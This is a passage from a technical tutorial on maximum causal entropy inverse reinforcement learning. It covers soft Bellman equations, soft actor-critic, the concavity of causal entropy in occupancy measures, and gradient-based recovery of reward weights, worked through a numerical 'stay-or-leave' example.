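where V* is the ordinary optimal value. The lower bound holds because the agent could always follow the ordinary optimal policy, whose entropy is never negative. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, use the same argument to show that the reward lost by acting soft-optimally is also at most α log|A|/(1 − γ). In stay-or-leave at α = 1 the bound is 1.386, while the soft value is only 0.598 above the ordinary value and the lost reward is 0.290.

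The policy depends only on the ratio of reward to the temperature α. Doubling every reward and α leaves the policy unchanged, so we can usually set α to 1.

### Improving a policy in rounds

Soft policy iteration is another way to solve the forward problem. It starts with any policy, computes that policy's soft values, and replaces the policy with one proportional to exp(Q/α). The single-decision formula guarantees that the new policy is at least as good in every state.

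In stay-or-leave, suppose we start with the policy that always leaves. Its Q values are 2.5 for staying and 3 for leaving, so the next policy stays with probability 0.378, and the one after that with probability 0.448. The three policies fall short of the best value by 0.598, 0.013 and 0.000007.

Cen and colleagues proved that the error shrinks by at least a factor of γ per round, whatever the temperature, and that convergence becomes much faster near the solution, as it does here. They also studied a version that moves only part of the way in each round. It reaches an error of ε in a number of rounds proportional to log(1/ε), whereas the earlier guarantee for the same method without entropy was proportional to 1/ε. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the drawback is that the method converges to the soft-optimal policy instead of the one with the highest reward. By their formula, getting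 within 0.1 of the best reward in stay-or-leave requires a temperature of about 0.018. In IRL this gap does not arise, because the soft-optimal policy is the target.

In large problems the computed values are approximate. Cen and colleagues showed that the cautious version still converges at the same rate until its error reaches a floor proportional to the error in the values. *StaQ* (2025) derives a similar floor for entropy-regularised policy iteration and shows that overestimating every action by the same amount does not affect the improvement step. *Policy and Value Iteration for Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Control* (2026) covers problems where evaluating a policy means solving a partial differential equation. It bounds the errors in the policy, its value and the gradient of that value after any number of rounds.

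### Learning from samples

The methods so far need the transition probabilities and a list of all the states. Soft Q-learning needs neither. The agent acts, records each state, action, reward and next state, and moves its estimate of Q(s,a) towards

r + γ α log Σ exp(Q(s′,a′)/α)

In the causal form, Q depends on the average of V over next states, so a single observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of the target for Q when V is held fixed. The 2008 path formula instead uses the log of an average of exponentials, so an estimate from a single transition is biased.

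Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues represented Q with a neural network to handle continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. The sum over actions then becomes an integral, which they estimated from sampled actions. Drawing actions in proportion to exp(Q/α) is also difficult, so they trained a second network to do it approximately.

Experiments compared soft Q-learning with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which learns a single action for each state. In a task with four equally good goals, soft Q-learning learned to reach all four, while DDPG learned to reach only one. In a maze where one of two similar routes was blocked, every soft Q-learning run found the open route, compared with 60% of DDPG runs.

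Soft actor-critic is a sample-based version of soft policy iteration. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained a critic to estimate the soft values of the current policy, and an actor network to minimise the KL divergence from its action probabilities to the distribution proportional to exp(Q/α). That distribution's normalising constant doesn't depend on the actor, so training can ignore it. Both the actor and the critic learn from stored experience, including actions that older policies took. The critic consists of two Q networks, and the algorithm uses the lower estimate to counter a tendency to overestimate.

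The actor is typically a Gaussian, which has a single peak, so it can't represent an expert who goes left or right equally often but never straight ahead. For finite action sets, Haarnoja and colleagues proved that exact soft policy iteration finds the best policy the actor can represent, but that may not be the soft-optimal policy.

The temperature also matters in practice. The researchers adjusted it by scaling the rewards, and reported that this scale was the only setting they needed to tune. When the rewards were too small, they had little effect and the policy became nearly uniform. When they were too large, the policy learned quickly at first but then explored too little and stopped improving.

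Soft actor-critic matched or beat the other methods on simulated robots, with a large lead on the harder tasks. These tests measured reward, and the evaluation used the policy's mean action instead of sampling from the policy because this often scored better. A high score therefore doesn't show that the policy's action probabilities are accurate, which IRL requires.

### Control as probabilistic inference

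We can also derive the soft Bellman equations through probabilistic inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* adds a binary variable to each turn that equals 1 if the turn was "optimal", which happens with probability exp(r(s,a)). Rewards must therefore be zero or less, but we can subtract a constant to ensure this. We then suppose that every turn was optimal and use Bayes' rule to infer which actions the agent took.

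On the last turn of stay-or-leave, subtracting 3 from both rewards makes the probability of a yes e⁻² = 0.135 for staying and 1 for leaving. If both actions were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the agent stayed, given a yes, is 0.135/1.135 = 0.119. This equals the soft-optimal probability of staying with one turn left.

For longer episodes, the calculation works backwards through time, finding at each turn the probability that all remaining turns are optimal. The logarithms of these probabilities are the soft values Q and V. When each action has only one possible result, these values satisfy the soft Bellman equations. When results are random, plain inference instead gives the over-optimistic path formula, because conditioning on every turn being optimal also makes lucky results more probable.

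This problem can become severe with discounting. The tutorial treats a discount factor γ as a probability of 1 − γ that the episode ends after each turn. In stay-or-leave, staying then earns 1, and the episode continues only if a coin lands heads. As with the gamble, under plain inference the agent can guarantee heads for a penalty of 0.69. Each stay is then worth a net 0.31, and the agent can repeat it forever, so the value of the start state is infinite.

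To keep the true odds, the tutorial considers only path distributions of the form

q(path) = p₀(s₀) Π P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) π(aₜ|sₜ)

and looks for the one with the smallest KL divergence to the distribution that plain inference gives. The true transition probabilities appear in both distributions, so they cancel, and the best policy is again the one that maximises reward plus causal entropy. Statisticians call this kind of restricted approximation structured variational inference. In the example, the coin keeps its true odds, staying is worth 1 + 0.5V again, and the value of the start state returns to 3.598.

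This kind of inference assumes that the agent knows how its environment works. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) starts from the harder problem of controlling an unknown system and presents K-learning, a modification of the framework for that case. The difference matters less in the basic form of MCE IRL, where both the expert and the observer know the transition probabilities.

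### Entropy as protection against changed rewards

The entropy bonus can also be interpreted without inference, as robustness to changes in the reward. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that an MDP with a convex penalty on the policy has the same value functions as one where an adversary may change the rewards within a certain set.

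In the stay-or-leave example with α = 1, the adversary sees the policy and then adds x to the reward for staying and y to the reward for leaving, subject to e⁻ˣ + e⁻ʸ ≤ 1. Both additions must be positive, but one can be close to zero if the other is large. If the agent always leaves, the adversary adds a large amount to staying and almost nothing to leaving, so the agent's return is only about 3.

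The soft-optimal policy guarantees the agent 3.598. The adversary's best response adds 0.799 to the reward for staying and 0.598 to the reward for leaving. Leaving is then worth 3.598, and staying is worth 1.799 + 0.5 × 3.598 = 3.598. Since both actions are worth the same under these rewards, the agent cannot do better by changing its policy.

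## Why the entropy term makes the objective non-linear

In ordinary reinforcement learning, at least one optimal policy is always deterministic. When causal entropy is added to the objective, there is only one optimal policy, and it gives every action some probability. This happens because expected return is linear in the occupancy measure and causal entropy is not.

Here, a function is linear if its value at a mixture of two points is the same mixture of its values at those points. It is concave if its value at the mixture is at least that high, and strictly concave if it is always higher when the points differ. Concave functions are easy to maximise over a convex set (a set that contains every mixture of its members) because any local maximum is also the global one. Whether the objective is linear or concave depends on what we mix, because mixing two policies is different from mixing their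 occupancy measures.

### Return is linear in visits but not in the policy

The return, Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a), is linear in ρ but usually not in the policy, because the chance of reaching a later decision is a product of earlier action probabilities.

Suppose an agent makes two choices in a row. A wrong first choice ends the episode, and a right second choice earns a reward of 1. If the agent chooses correctly with probability p the first time and q the second time, its return is γpq. With γ = 0.5, an agent that is always wrong gets 0 and one that is always right gets 0.5. Averaging their action probabilities gives p = q = 0.5 and a return of 0.125, which is below 0.25, the average of their returns, so the return is not concave in the policy. It isn't convex either, because the policies p = 1, q = 0 and p = 0, q = 1 both get 0, but averaging their action probabilities gives a return of 0.125.

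We can instead average the two agents' occupancy measures. The agent that is always right has a discounted count of 1 for the right first choice and 0.5 for the right second choice. Both counts are 0 for the agent that is always wrong. The averages are 0.5 and 0.25, which are the counts for the policy p = 0.5, q = 1. This policy returns 0.25, the average of the two agents' returns. Its q is 1 because only the agent that is always right reaches the second choice.

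In stay-or-leave, an agent that stays with probability p at every turn has a return of (3 − 2p)/(1 − 0.5p), which is non-linear in p. If x is the discounted count of stays, the discounted count of departures is 1 − 0.5x by the flow equation. The return is then x + 3(1 − 0.5x) = 3 − 0.5x, which is linear in x.

### Causal entropy is concave in visits

The expected discounted total of any quantity that depends on the state and action is the sum of ρ(s,a) times that quantity. For −log π(a|s), the total is the causal entropy. Writing ρ(s) for Σ ρ(s,a′), the discounted visits to state s, we can replace π(a|s) by ρ(s,a)/ρ(s):

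H̄(ρ) = −Σ ρ(s,a) log( ρ(s,a) / ρ(s) )

The entropy H̄ has the form of a return in which the reward for each action is −log π(a|s). This reward changes whenever a change in ρ changes the policy, so H̄ is not linear in ρ.

Ho and Ermon proved that H̄ is concave, using the log-sum inequality. For positive numbers,

(a₁ + a₂) log( (a₁ + a₂)/(b₁ + b₂) ) ≤ a₁ log(a₁/b₁) + a₂ log(a₂/b₂)

with equality only when a₁/b₁ = a₂/b₂. Take two occupancy measures, ρ and ρ′, and mix them with weights λ and 1 − λ. For each state and action, set

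a₁ = λρ(s,a), a₂ = (1 − λ)ρ′(s,a), b₁ = λρ(s), b₂ = (1 − λ)ρ′(s)

The weights cancel inside the logarithms on the right. Summing over all states and actions and reversing the signs gives

H̄(λρ + (1 − λ)ρ′) ≥ λH̄(ρ) + (1 − λ)H̄(ρ′)

Equality requires the two policies to agree in every state they both visit. For valid occupancy measures, this makes ρ and ρ′ identical. Both policies visit the same starting states and act alike there, so they reach the same next states with the same probabilities, and the same argument applies at each later step. H̄ is therefore strictly concave on the valid occupancy measures, but not on all non-negative ρ, because doubling every entry doubles H̄.

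Strict concavity in the occupancy measure ρ determines the optimal policy only in the states it visits. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) therefore limits the one-to-one match between policies and occupancy measures to states reachable from the start. The soft-optimal policy gives every action positive probability, so it visits all of these states. Its behavior in other states affects neither return nor entropy.

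Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, proved concavity in another way. The derivative of H̄ with respect to ρ(s,a) is −log π(a|s), and the tangent plane to H̄ at ρ′ works out as −Σ ρ(s,a) log π′(a|s). The height of this plane above H̄ is

Σ ρ(s) KL( π(·|s) ‖ π′(·|s) )

This is never negative, so the causal entropy never rises above its tangent planes, which makes it concave. The tangent plane is also the expected log loss of a forecaster who predicts π′ when the expert follows π. Concavity therefore means no forecaster's expected loss can be lower than the expert's causal entropy.

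Neu and colleagues wrote that concavity was straightforward to show for episodes that never revisit a state, but not obvious in general. They seem not to have known of Ho and Ermon's proof from the year before. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the set of occupancy measures is also convex when states and actions are continuous.

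Another possible bonus is −Σ ρ log ρ, the Shannon entropy of the occupancy measure itself. It is also concave, but it rewards the agent for spreading its visits over many states. In Neu and colleagues' comparison of the two, the solution with the Shannon entropy bonus comes from minimising a single log-sum-exp over every state and action in the MDP, whereas causal entropy leads to a separate log-sum-exp for each state, which gives the soft Bellman equations.

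### The trade-off in stay-or-leave

Because one number, x, describes every policy in stay-or-leave, we can see the whole problem in a short table (with α = 1):

| Discounted stays x | Probability of staying | Return | Causal entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 2.75 | 0.841 | 3.591 |
| 0.580 | 0.450 | 2.710 | 0.888 | 3.598 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 2.5 | 0.955 | 3.455 |
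| 1.5 | 0.857 | 2.25 | 0.718 | 2.968 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Mixing the occupancy measures of always staying and always leaving in equal parts gives x = 1. The mixture's return is 2.5, the average of the two policies' returns of 2 and 3, but its entropy is 0.955, even though both policies have zero entropy.

An agent that tosses a coin once, then either leaves at once or stays at every turn, also has x = 1, but its causal entropy is only 0.69. H̄ gives the entropy of the policy that stays with probability 2/3 at every turn. In general, H̄(ρ) is the highest causal entropy that any behaviour with visits ρ can have. An agent that remembers its past may use different action probabilities after different histories, but replacing them with their average never lowers the entropy, so memory gives the agent no advantage here.

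The slope of the entropy is −log p + 0.5 log(1 − p), where p is the probability of staying. This slope tends to +∞ as x approaches 0 and to −∞ as x approaches 2, while the return falls at a constant rate of 0.5. However small the temperature, a little randomness therefore raises the entropy term by more than it lowers the return, so the best point is never at an end of the line. Setting the slope equal to 0.5 gives p = 0.450, the same answer as the soft Bellman equations.

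Without entropy, the return is highest at an end of the line unless the line is flat. If staying earned 1.5 instead of 1, the line would be flat because every policy would return 3. Adding causal entropy would then make staying with probability 0.618 the single best policy.

Lowering the temperature moves the best point steadily from x = 0.894, where entropy is highest, towards x = 0. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which the soft-optimal occupancy measures follow the path of steepest increase in return, with distance measured by the curvature of the entropy term.

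### A bonus that no fixed reward can replace

No fixed reward function gives every policy a return equal to its causal entropy, so we cannot treat the entropy bonus as an additional reward and use ordinary reinforcement learning. In stay-or-leave, always staying and always leaving both have zero entropy, so such a reward function would have to give both a return of 0. Because return is linear in x, every policy in between would also have a return of 0, but those policies have positive entropy.

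A fixed reward can match the bonus at a single policy. Suppose we pay the agent an extra −log π*(a|s), where π* is the soft-optimal policy. With α = 1, log π* is Q − V, so the new reward is

r(s,a) − log π*(a|s) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Over an episode, the expected V of each new state cancels the one subtracted at the previous step, leaving only V at the start. In stay-or-leave, staying now earns 1.799, leaving earns 3.598, and every policy returns 3.598. The adversary chose the same rewards when we interpreted entropy as protection against changed rewards. Every policy, including the soft-optimal one, is optimal under these rewards, so an algorithm that adds −log π to the reward has to keep updating the bonus as the policy changes.

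The bonus also makes present choices depend on future entropy. Gleave and Toyer differentiate the causal entropy with respect to the probability of taking action a in state s at time t. The result is the discounted probability of being in s at that time, multiplied by

−1 − log π(a|s) + (expected discounted entropy after taking a)

The −1 is the same for every action, so it does not affect the choice between them. The last term favours actions that lead to more random decisions later. Suppose all rewards in the two-choice problem are zero. Choosing right first leads to another free choice, worth 0.5 × log 2 = 0.347, so the agent chooses right with probability e^0.347/(1 + e^0.347) = 0.586.

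The derivative of the causal entropy with respect to the occupancy measure of a state-action pair is just −log π(a|s). It has no term for the future because the flow equations already link the choice of action to later state visits.

### Three ways to write the same problem

MCE IRL looks for the behaviour with the highest causal entropy among those that match the expert's feature totals. Whether this problem is convex, meaning that it has a concave objective and a convex set of candidates, depends on the variables used to write it. Ziebart and colleagues treated it as convex in 2010, while Gleave and Toyer use different variables and say that it "is not convex in general".

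In the 2010 version, each variable is the causally conditioned probability P(a‖s) of a whole sequence of actions, given a whole sequence of states. The probability of an episode is P(a‖s) times the probabilities of its starting state and transitions, which the agent cannot change, so the feature totals are linear in the variables. The rule that no action may depend on later states is linear too. Without discounting, the causal entropy is a sum of concave terms of the form −c z log z, where z is one of the variables and c is a non-negative constant. In the two-choice problem, the sequence "right, right" has its own variable z in place of the product pq, so the return is γz. The drawback is that a problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 20 turns has about 10²⁶ variables.

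Gleave and Toyer use the action probabilities themselves, one for each action, state and time. There are far fewer of these, but multiplying them together makes the problem non-convex. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2024) identifies the feature-matching constraint as the cause. In the two-choice problem with γ = 0.5, suppose the expert's discounted total of successes is 0.125, so that pq must be 0.25. The policies p = 1, q = 0.25 and p = 0.25, q = 1 both match this total. Their average, p = q = 0.625, does not match because its total is 0.195.

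The causal entropy can also fail to be concave in the policy. In stay-or-leave with γ = 0.99, it is 1.37 when the probability of staying is 0.5 and 2.98 when it is 0.9. At the midpoint, 0.7, the entropy is 1.99, which is below the average of the two, 2.18. This happens because a small rise in the probability of staying adds many more decisions when that probability is already high.

Occupancy measures combine the advantages of both. There are few of them, the constraints are linear and the entropy is concave.

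| Variables | Return and feature totals | Causal entropy | Suits endless episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probabilities P(a‖s) | Linear | Concave | No |
| Action probabilities π(a\|s) | Products of variables | Not always concave | Yes |
| Occupancy measure ρ(s,a) | Linear | Concave | Yes |

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* uses the term "hidden convexity" for problems like this, which become convex after an invertible change of variables. Gleave and Toyer write the problem in a non-convex form, but the change of variables explains why they can still apply a standard method for convex problems, which introduces a dual problem with the reward weights as its variables.

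Path probabilities do not suit endless episodes because a single infinite path usually has probability zero. Anahtarci and colleagues note that without a finite horizon the distribution over paths becomes ill-defined, so the classical maximum entropy principle generally fails, and they use causal entropy instead. They then use occupancy measures to make the problem convex.

The hidden convexity disappears if the agent can't see the state. Suppose the agent in the two-choice problem cannot tell the first choice from the second and has no memory. It must then use the same probability p for both, so its discounted counts of right first and second choices are p and 0.5p². These points form a curve, and mixtures of them lie off it. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) handles problems of this kind, called partially observable MDPs, by repeatedly replacing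 the problem with a linear approximation around the latest solution. This method scales to tens of thousands of states but guarantees only a locally optimal policy.

Djeumou and colleagues also write that maximising ordinary rather than causal entropy is non-convex even in a fully visible MDP. If they mean the joint entropy of states and actions, this seems too strong. Joint entropy is causal entropy plus the entropy of the starting state, which is constant, and the entropy of the transitions, which is linear in ρ, so the sum is still concave.

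### Discounting and long-run averages

If an episode never ends and the policy always keeps some minimum randomness, its undiscounted causal entropy is infinite. Two such policies would both have infinite entropy, even if one were far more random than the other. Discounting keeps the entropy finite, at no more than log|A|/(1 − γ).

Discounting also makes later randomness count for less. With γ = 0.5, the entropy of a decision ten turns from now has a weight of about one thousandth, so how predictable the agent is by then has almost no effect on the objective.

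Gleave and Toyer note that the entropy needs discounting to be consistent with the discounted return. If only the rewards were discounted, future rewards would shrink by a factor of γᵗ after t turns while the entropy bonus would not. The agent would then act as if the temperature were α/γᵗ, becoming steadily more random. With γ = 0.5, the temperature would be 32 times higher after five turns. Using the same discount for both keeps the temperature constant, so the best policy does not depend on time.

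The alternative is to drop discounting and use long-run averages. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, define causal entropy as

H(π) = lim (1/T) Σ E[ −log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

where the sum covers the first T turns and T grows without limit. Early and late decisions now have equal weight. The occupancy measure becomes the long-run fraction of time that the agent spends on each state and action, and the starting state drops out of the flow equation.

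To ensure that these fractions exist, Alkır and colleagues assume that under every policy, the process keeps returning to its states and settles into one long-run pattern. Stay-or-leave doesn't meet this condition. An agent that sometimes leaves will eventually finish the episode and make no more choices, so its average entropy is zero, like that of an agent that always stays. If leaving instead returned the agent to the start, both actions would lead to the same place and differ only in their immediate rewards. The agent would then stay with probability 0.119, for an average reward of 2.762 and an average entropy of 0.365.

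The soft Bellman equations also become harder to solve. Without a discount, a soft backup may not shrink the difference between two guesses at the values. The values are no longer unique, since adding the same constant to every state's value gives another solution. Alkır and colleagues restore the shrinking by subtracting a part of the transition probabilities shared by every state and action. If the shared part sums to 0.2, the remaining probabilities sum to 0.8, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.8.

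### Which goals an entropy bonus can express

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying an objective. They asked which rankings of policies each one can produce, considering only policies that depend on the current state. One of the 17 is regularised reinforcement learning, which maximises

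E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁) − α F(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

where F can be any function of the action probabilities in a state. The MCE objective is the case where F is the negative entropy and the reward ignores the next state.

Setting α to zero recovers ordinary rewards, so regularised objectives can produce every ranking that ordinary rewards can, as well as others. No ordinary reward in stay-or-leave ranks the policy with x = 1 above both always staying and always leaving, because a straight line can't be higher in the middle than at both ends. The MCE objective ranks it above both if the temperature is high enough.

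Subramani and colleagues also proved that regularised objectives depend only on the probabilities of the paths a policy produces, and that any such objective is a function of the occupancy measure. Rewriting a regularised objective in terms of occupancy measures therefore loses no information.

Regularised objectives still cannot express everything. Subramani and colleagues found that each of these five kinds of objective can produce a ranking that the other four cannot:

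- regularised objectives
- rewards that depend on a limited memory of the past
- logical conditions on the whole path
- long-run average rewards
- a non-linear function of the expected return

Regularised objectives can't express some preferences. Suppose an agent visits two states in turn, whatever it does, and chooses action A or B in each. We want it to take different actions in the two states, but don't mind which it takes first. A regularised objective is then a sum of two terms, one for each state. The second term would have to score B above A if the agent took A first, and A above B if it took B first. It can't do both, because it doesn't depend on the first action. Abel and colleagues used a similar ranking to show the limits of ordinary rewards, and Subramani and colleagues adapted their proof for several other kinds of objective. A common remedy is to include the first action in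 the description of the second state.

Because F has a fixed form and the temperature is positive, the MCE objective can express much less than regularised objectives in general. It can't rank policies by return alone. In stay-or-leave, the policy that always leaves has the highest return, but the MCE objective always ranks a policy that occasionally stays above it. It also can't express indifference over a range of policies. Subramani and colleagues give the example of wanting some path to have at least a certain probability, without caring how much higher the probability is. A strictly concave objective can't be flat over a range, so it can't represent an expert who wants to leave at least half the time and is otherwise indifferent.

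IRL doesn't require a model to match the expert's whole ranking of policies, because the observer sees only the policy the expert chose. The expert who is indifferent between all probabilities of leaving above one half might happen to leave 55% of the time, and the MCE model with the original rewards would fit that behaviour almost perfectly.

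## Recovering reward weights by matching features

The inverse problem is to find the policy with the highest causal entropy among those whose discounted feature totals match the expert's. Solving this problem also produces a reward, although the problem is defined without one.

### From constraints to rewards

With μ(π) again standing for the feature totals of a policy π, and μ_E for the expert's, the primal problem is

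maximise H(π) subject to μ(π) = μ_E

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to attach a price, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each feature. The vector θ of multipliers gives the Lagrangian:

L(π, θ) = H(π) + θ·(μ(π) − μ_E)

With θ fixed, the term θ·μ_E in the Lagrangian is constant. The remaining terms, H(π) + θ·μ(π), are the discounted causal entropy plus the discounted return under the reward r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a). Maximising the Lagrangian over policies is therefore the forward problem with a temperature of 1, and the multipliers θ act as reward weights.

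Occupancy measures, which make the problem convex, show this one action at a time. The flow equations are constraints too, so each state also gets a multiplier, V(s). The derivative of the full Lagrangian with respect to ρ(s,a) is

−log π(a|s) + θ·φ(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s)

Setting this to zero gives π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so V(s) must be the log-sum-exp of the Q values. The soft value of a state is therefore the multiplier on its flow equation. Gleave and Toyer use time-varying policies and a finite number of turns, and get the same equations from the constraint that action probabilities sum to 1.

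The highest value of the Lagrangian for a given θ is the dual function:

g(θ) = Σ p₀(s) V(s) − θ·μ_E

where V now holds the soft values for the reward θ·φ. For a policy that matches the expert's totals, the Lagrangian is just the entropy, so g(θ) is never below the entropy of any matching policy. The dual problem is to find the θ that makes this ceiling as low as possible. The Lagrangian is linear in θ for each policy, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, so g has no false minima.

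Its gradient is simple:

∇g(θ) = μ(π_θ) − μ_E

where π_θ is the soft-optimal policy for θ. Changing θ also changes the best policy, but this has no first-order effect on g because π_θ is already at a maximum. If the model collects less of a feature than the expert does, we raise that feature's weight.

If the gradient reaches zero, the policy π_θ matches the expert, so g(θ) equals the entropy of π_θ. No matching policy can have a higher entropy than g(θ), so we have solved both problems. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025), in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, use this argument for infinite-horizon problems. The argument doesn't need convexity, so the method also works for Gleave and Toyer's non-convex version.

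### The algorithm and its cost

The exact algorithm needs the transition probabilities, the features and a set of demonstrations:

1. Average the discounted feature totals of the demonstrations to estimate μ_E, and pick any starting θ.
2. Run soft value iteration with the reward θ·φ to get the policy π_θ.
3. Starting from p₀, push the visits forward through the policy and the transitions, discounting at each step, to get the occupancy measure ρ.
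4. Sum ρ(s,a)φ(s,a) over all states and actions to get μ(π_θ).
5. Replace θ with θ + η(μ_E − μ(π_θ)), where η is the step size.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the totals agree closely enough.

Steps 2 and 3 take most of the time. Each sweep of soft value iteration goes through every state, action and next state, which takes up to |S|²|A| multiplications for |S| states and |A| actions. In an example from *A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Heim, 2019), ships head for a port on a 100-by-100 grid and can move in four directions, which makes 400 million multiplications per sweep. Heim recommends storing only the next states that an action can lead to. If every move has three possible results, this cuts the number to 120,000.

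A sweep of the forward pass takes as much computation as a sweep of the backward pass. (In small problems we can solve the flow equations directly, which takes about |S|³ operations.) With γ = 0.99, each gradient step needs about 690 sweeps in each direction to reduce the error a thousandfold. Starting from the previous step's values reduces the number of sweeps, since θ changes only a little between steps.

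Heim's version has no discounting and relies on terminal states to end each episode, so step 2 can fail. For example, in stay-or-leave with a reward of 0 for staying and θ for leaving, no finite V satisfies the required equation V = log(exp(V) + exp(θ)).

The same weights apply in every state, including states that never appear in the demonstrations. In such a state, the learned policy gives actions different probabilities if they differ in their features or in where they lead. Heim also writes that the policy should choose uniformly in these states, which is not what the algorithm computes.

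### Fitting stay-or-leave

The model has a single feature, which is 1 for leaving and 0 for staying, so its reward is θ for leaving and 0 for staying. The demonstrations come from the soft-optimal agent described earlier, which stays with probability 0.450 and has a discounted count of leaving of 0.710.

The soft Bellman equations reduce to x² = x + exp(θ), where x = exp(V/2), and the model stays with probability 1/x. Its discounted count of leaving works out as

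c(θ) = 1 − 1/√(1 + 4 exp(θ))

At θ = 0, the model leaves with probability 0.382 and its count is 0.553. This is 0.157 too low, so θ must rise. With a step size of 5, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

| Steps taken | θ | Probability of leaving | Discounted count of leaving | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.382 | 0.553 | 0.157 |
| 1 | 0.785 | 0.515 | 0.680 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.934 | 0.539 | 0.701 | 0.009 |
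| 3 | 0.978 | 0.547 | 0.707 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.993 | 0.549 | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Limit | 1.000 | 0.550 | 0.710 | 0 |

The dual function falls from 0.962 at θ = 0 to 0.888, the expert's causal entropy, at θ = 1. The expert's actual rewards were 1 and 3, not 0 and 1, but both pairs lead to the same policy.

The weight θ is also the rate at which the highest possible causal entropy falls as the required count of leaving rises. Requiring a count 0.01 higher would lower that entropy by about 0.01 × θ = 0.01.

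A step size of 5 works here because g curves very gently. For the general case, Anahtarci and colleagues proved that gradient steps converge if the step size is at most 1/L, where

L = K²(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)³

and K is the length of the longest feature vector. In stay-or-leave L is 12, and with steps of 1/12 the algorithm needs about 400 rounds to get within 0.01 of the answer, instead of four. At γ = 0.99, L is about 2 million. The bound shows that some step size is safe, but it's far too cautious to use as a setting.

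### When no finite weights fit

Two things could go wrong with the dual. Its lowest value might exceed the highest entropy of any matching policy (a duality gap), or g might keep falling without reaching a minimum.

The first can't happen if some policy matches the totals, because the occupancy form has a concave objective on a bounded convex set. The second can't happen if some matching policy gives every action a positive probability in every state it can reach, which is Slater's condition applied to this problem. Heim reports that Ziebart and colleagues showed that their problem satisfies this condition, but whether it holds depends on the expert.

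The feature totals of all possible policies form a convex set. Finite weights exist if the expert's totals lie inside this set, but not if they lie on its edge. In stay-or-leave, the possible counts of leaving run from 0 to 1, and an expert who always leaves has a count of exactly 1. Every finite θ gives a lower count, so the algorithm keeps raising θ forever. With a step size of 5, θ is about 10 after 100 steps and about 14 after 1,000. By then the policy nearly matches the expert's, staying less than once in a thousand turns, but the size of the weight depends mostly on how long we ran the algorithm.

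Finite weights also can't match the feature totals of any expert who is exactly optimal for some weighted sum of the features, unless every policy earns the same under that sum. A policy that matched the expert's totals would earn as much as the expert under the expert's reward, but a soft-optimal policy with finite weights earns less because it sometimes takes each of the worse actions.

A deterministic expert does not always cause this problem. An expert who stays exactly once and then leaves has a count of 0.5, which is well inside the range. The algorithm converges to θ = log 0.75 ≈ −0.29, which gives a policy that leaves with probability 1/3 at every turn.

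The totals can also reach the edge by chance. With only five demonstrations from the agent that leaves with probability 0.55, there is a 5% chance that it leaves at once in all five. Then θ goes to infinity, even though the agent often stays.

Noisy averages can even fall outside the set, where no policy can match them. For example, an agent might choose between playing safe and taking a gamble with even odds, with one feature counting wins and the other counting losses. In ten demonstrations, the agent gambles four times, winning three and losing one. The averages are 0.3 wins and 0.1 losses, but every policy has equal expected wins and losses. The algorithm converges to gambling with probability 0.4, which gives 0.2 of each. Each further step raises the weight on wins by 0.1η and lowers the weight on losses by 0.1η. The policy stays the same because it depends only on the sum of the weights,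 but the inferred rewards for winning and losing keep moving further apart.

Cutting recordings short has a similar effect. With γ = 0.9, a feature that always equals 1 has a discounted total of 10 under every policy in an endless task. A recording cut off after 32 steps gives 9.66, which no policy can match.

The usual remedy is to require only an approximate match. If each total may miss its target by up to ε, the dual function gains a penalty of ε Σ|θⱼ|. If we instead subtract a multiple of the squared misses from the entropy, the dual gains a multiple of Σθⱼ². Both penalties discourage large weights. In the gambling example, any ε above 0.1 gives finite weights.

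The drawback is that the recovered weight θ now depends on the slack ε. For the expert who always leaves, ε = 0.05 gives θ = 4.6 and ε = 0.01 gives θ = 7.8. Both values correctly imply that the expert strongly prefers leaving, but we can't determine from the data which one to believe.

### Tasks without a deadline

Ziebart and colleagues (2010) worked with episodes of finite length, but many tasks, such as managing a queue of aircraft, have no natural end. *Infinite time horizon maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning* (Bloem and Bambos, 2014) extends the method to these tasks by discounting both the entropy and the feature totals. It shows that the solution is a "soft Bellman policy", meaning a policy that is soft-optimal for some θ.

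Their algorithms repeat the loop above, solving for a soft Bellman policy, evaluating it, and updating the parameters θ with a gradient step. Under some assumptions this finds the best θ. They adapted methods from dynamic programming and reinforcement learning to solve for the policy. To evaluate it, they could either compute the feature totals exactly or estimate them by simulating episodes. They compared three algorithms of this type on demonstrations from a simple model of a queuing network, inspired by air traffic management.

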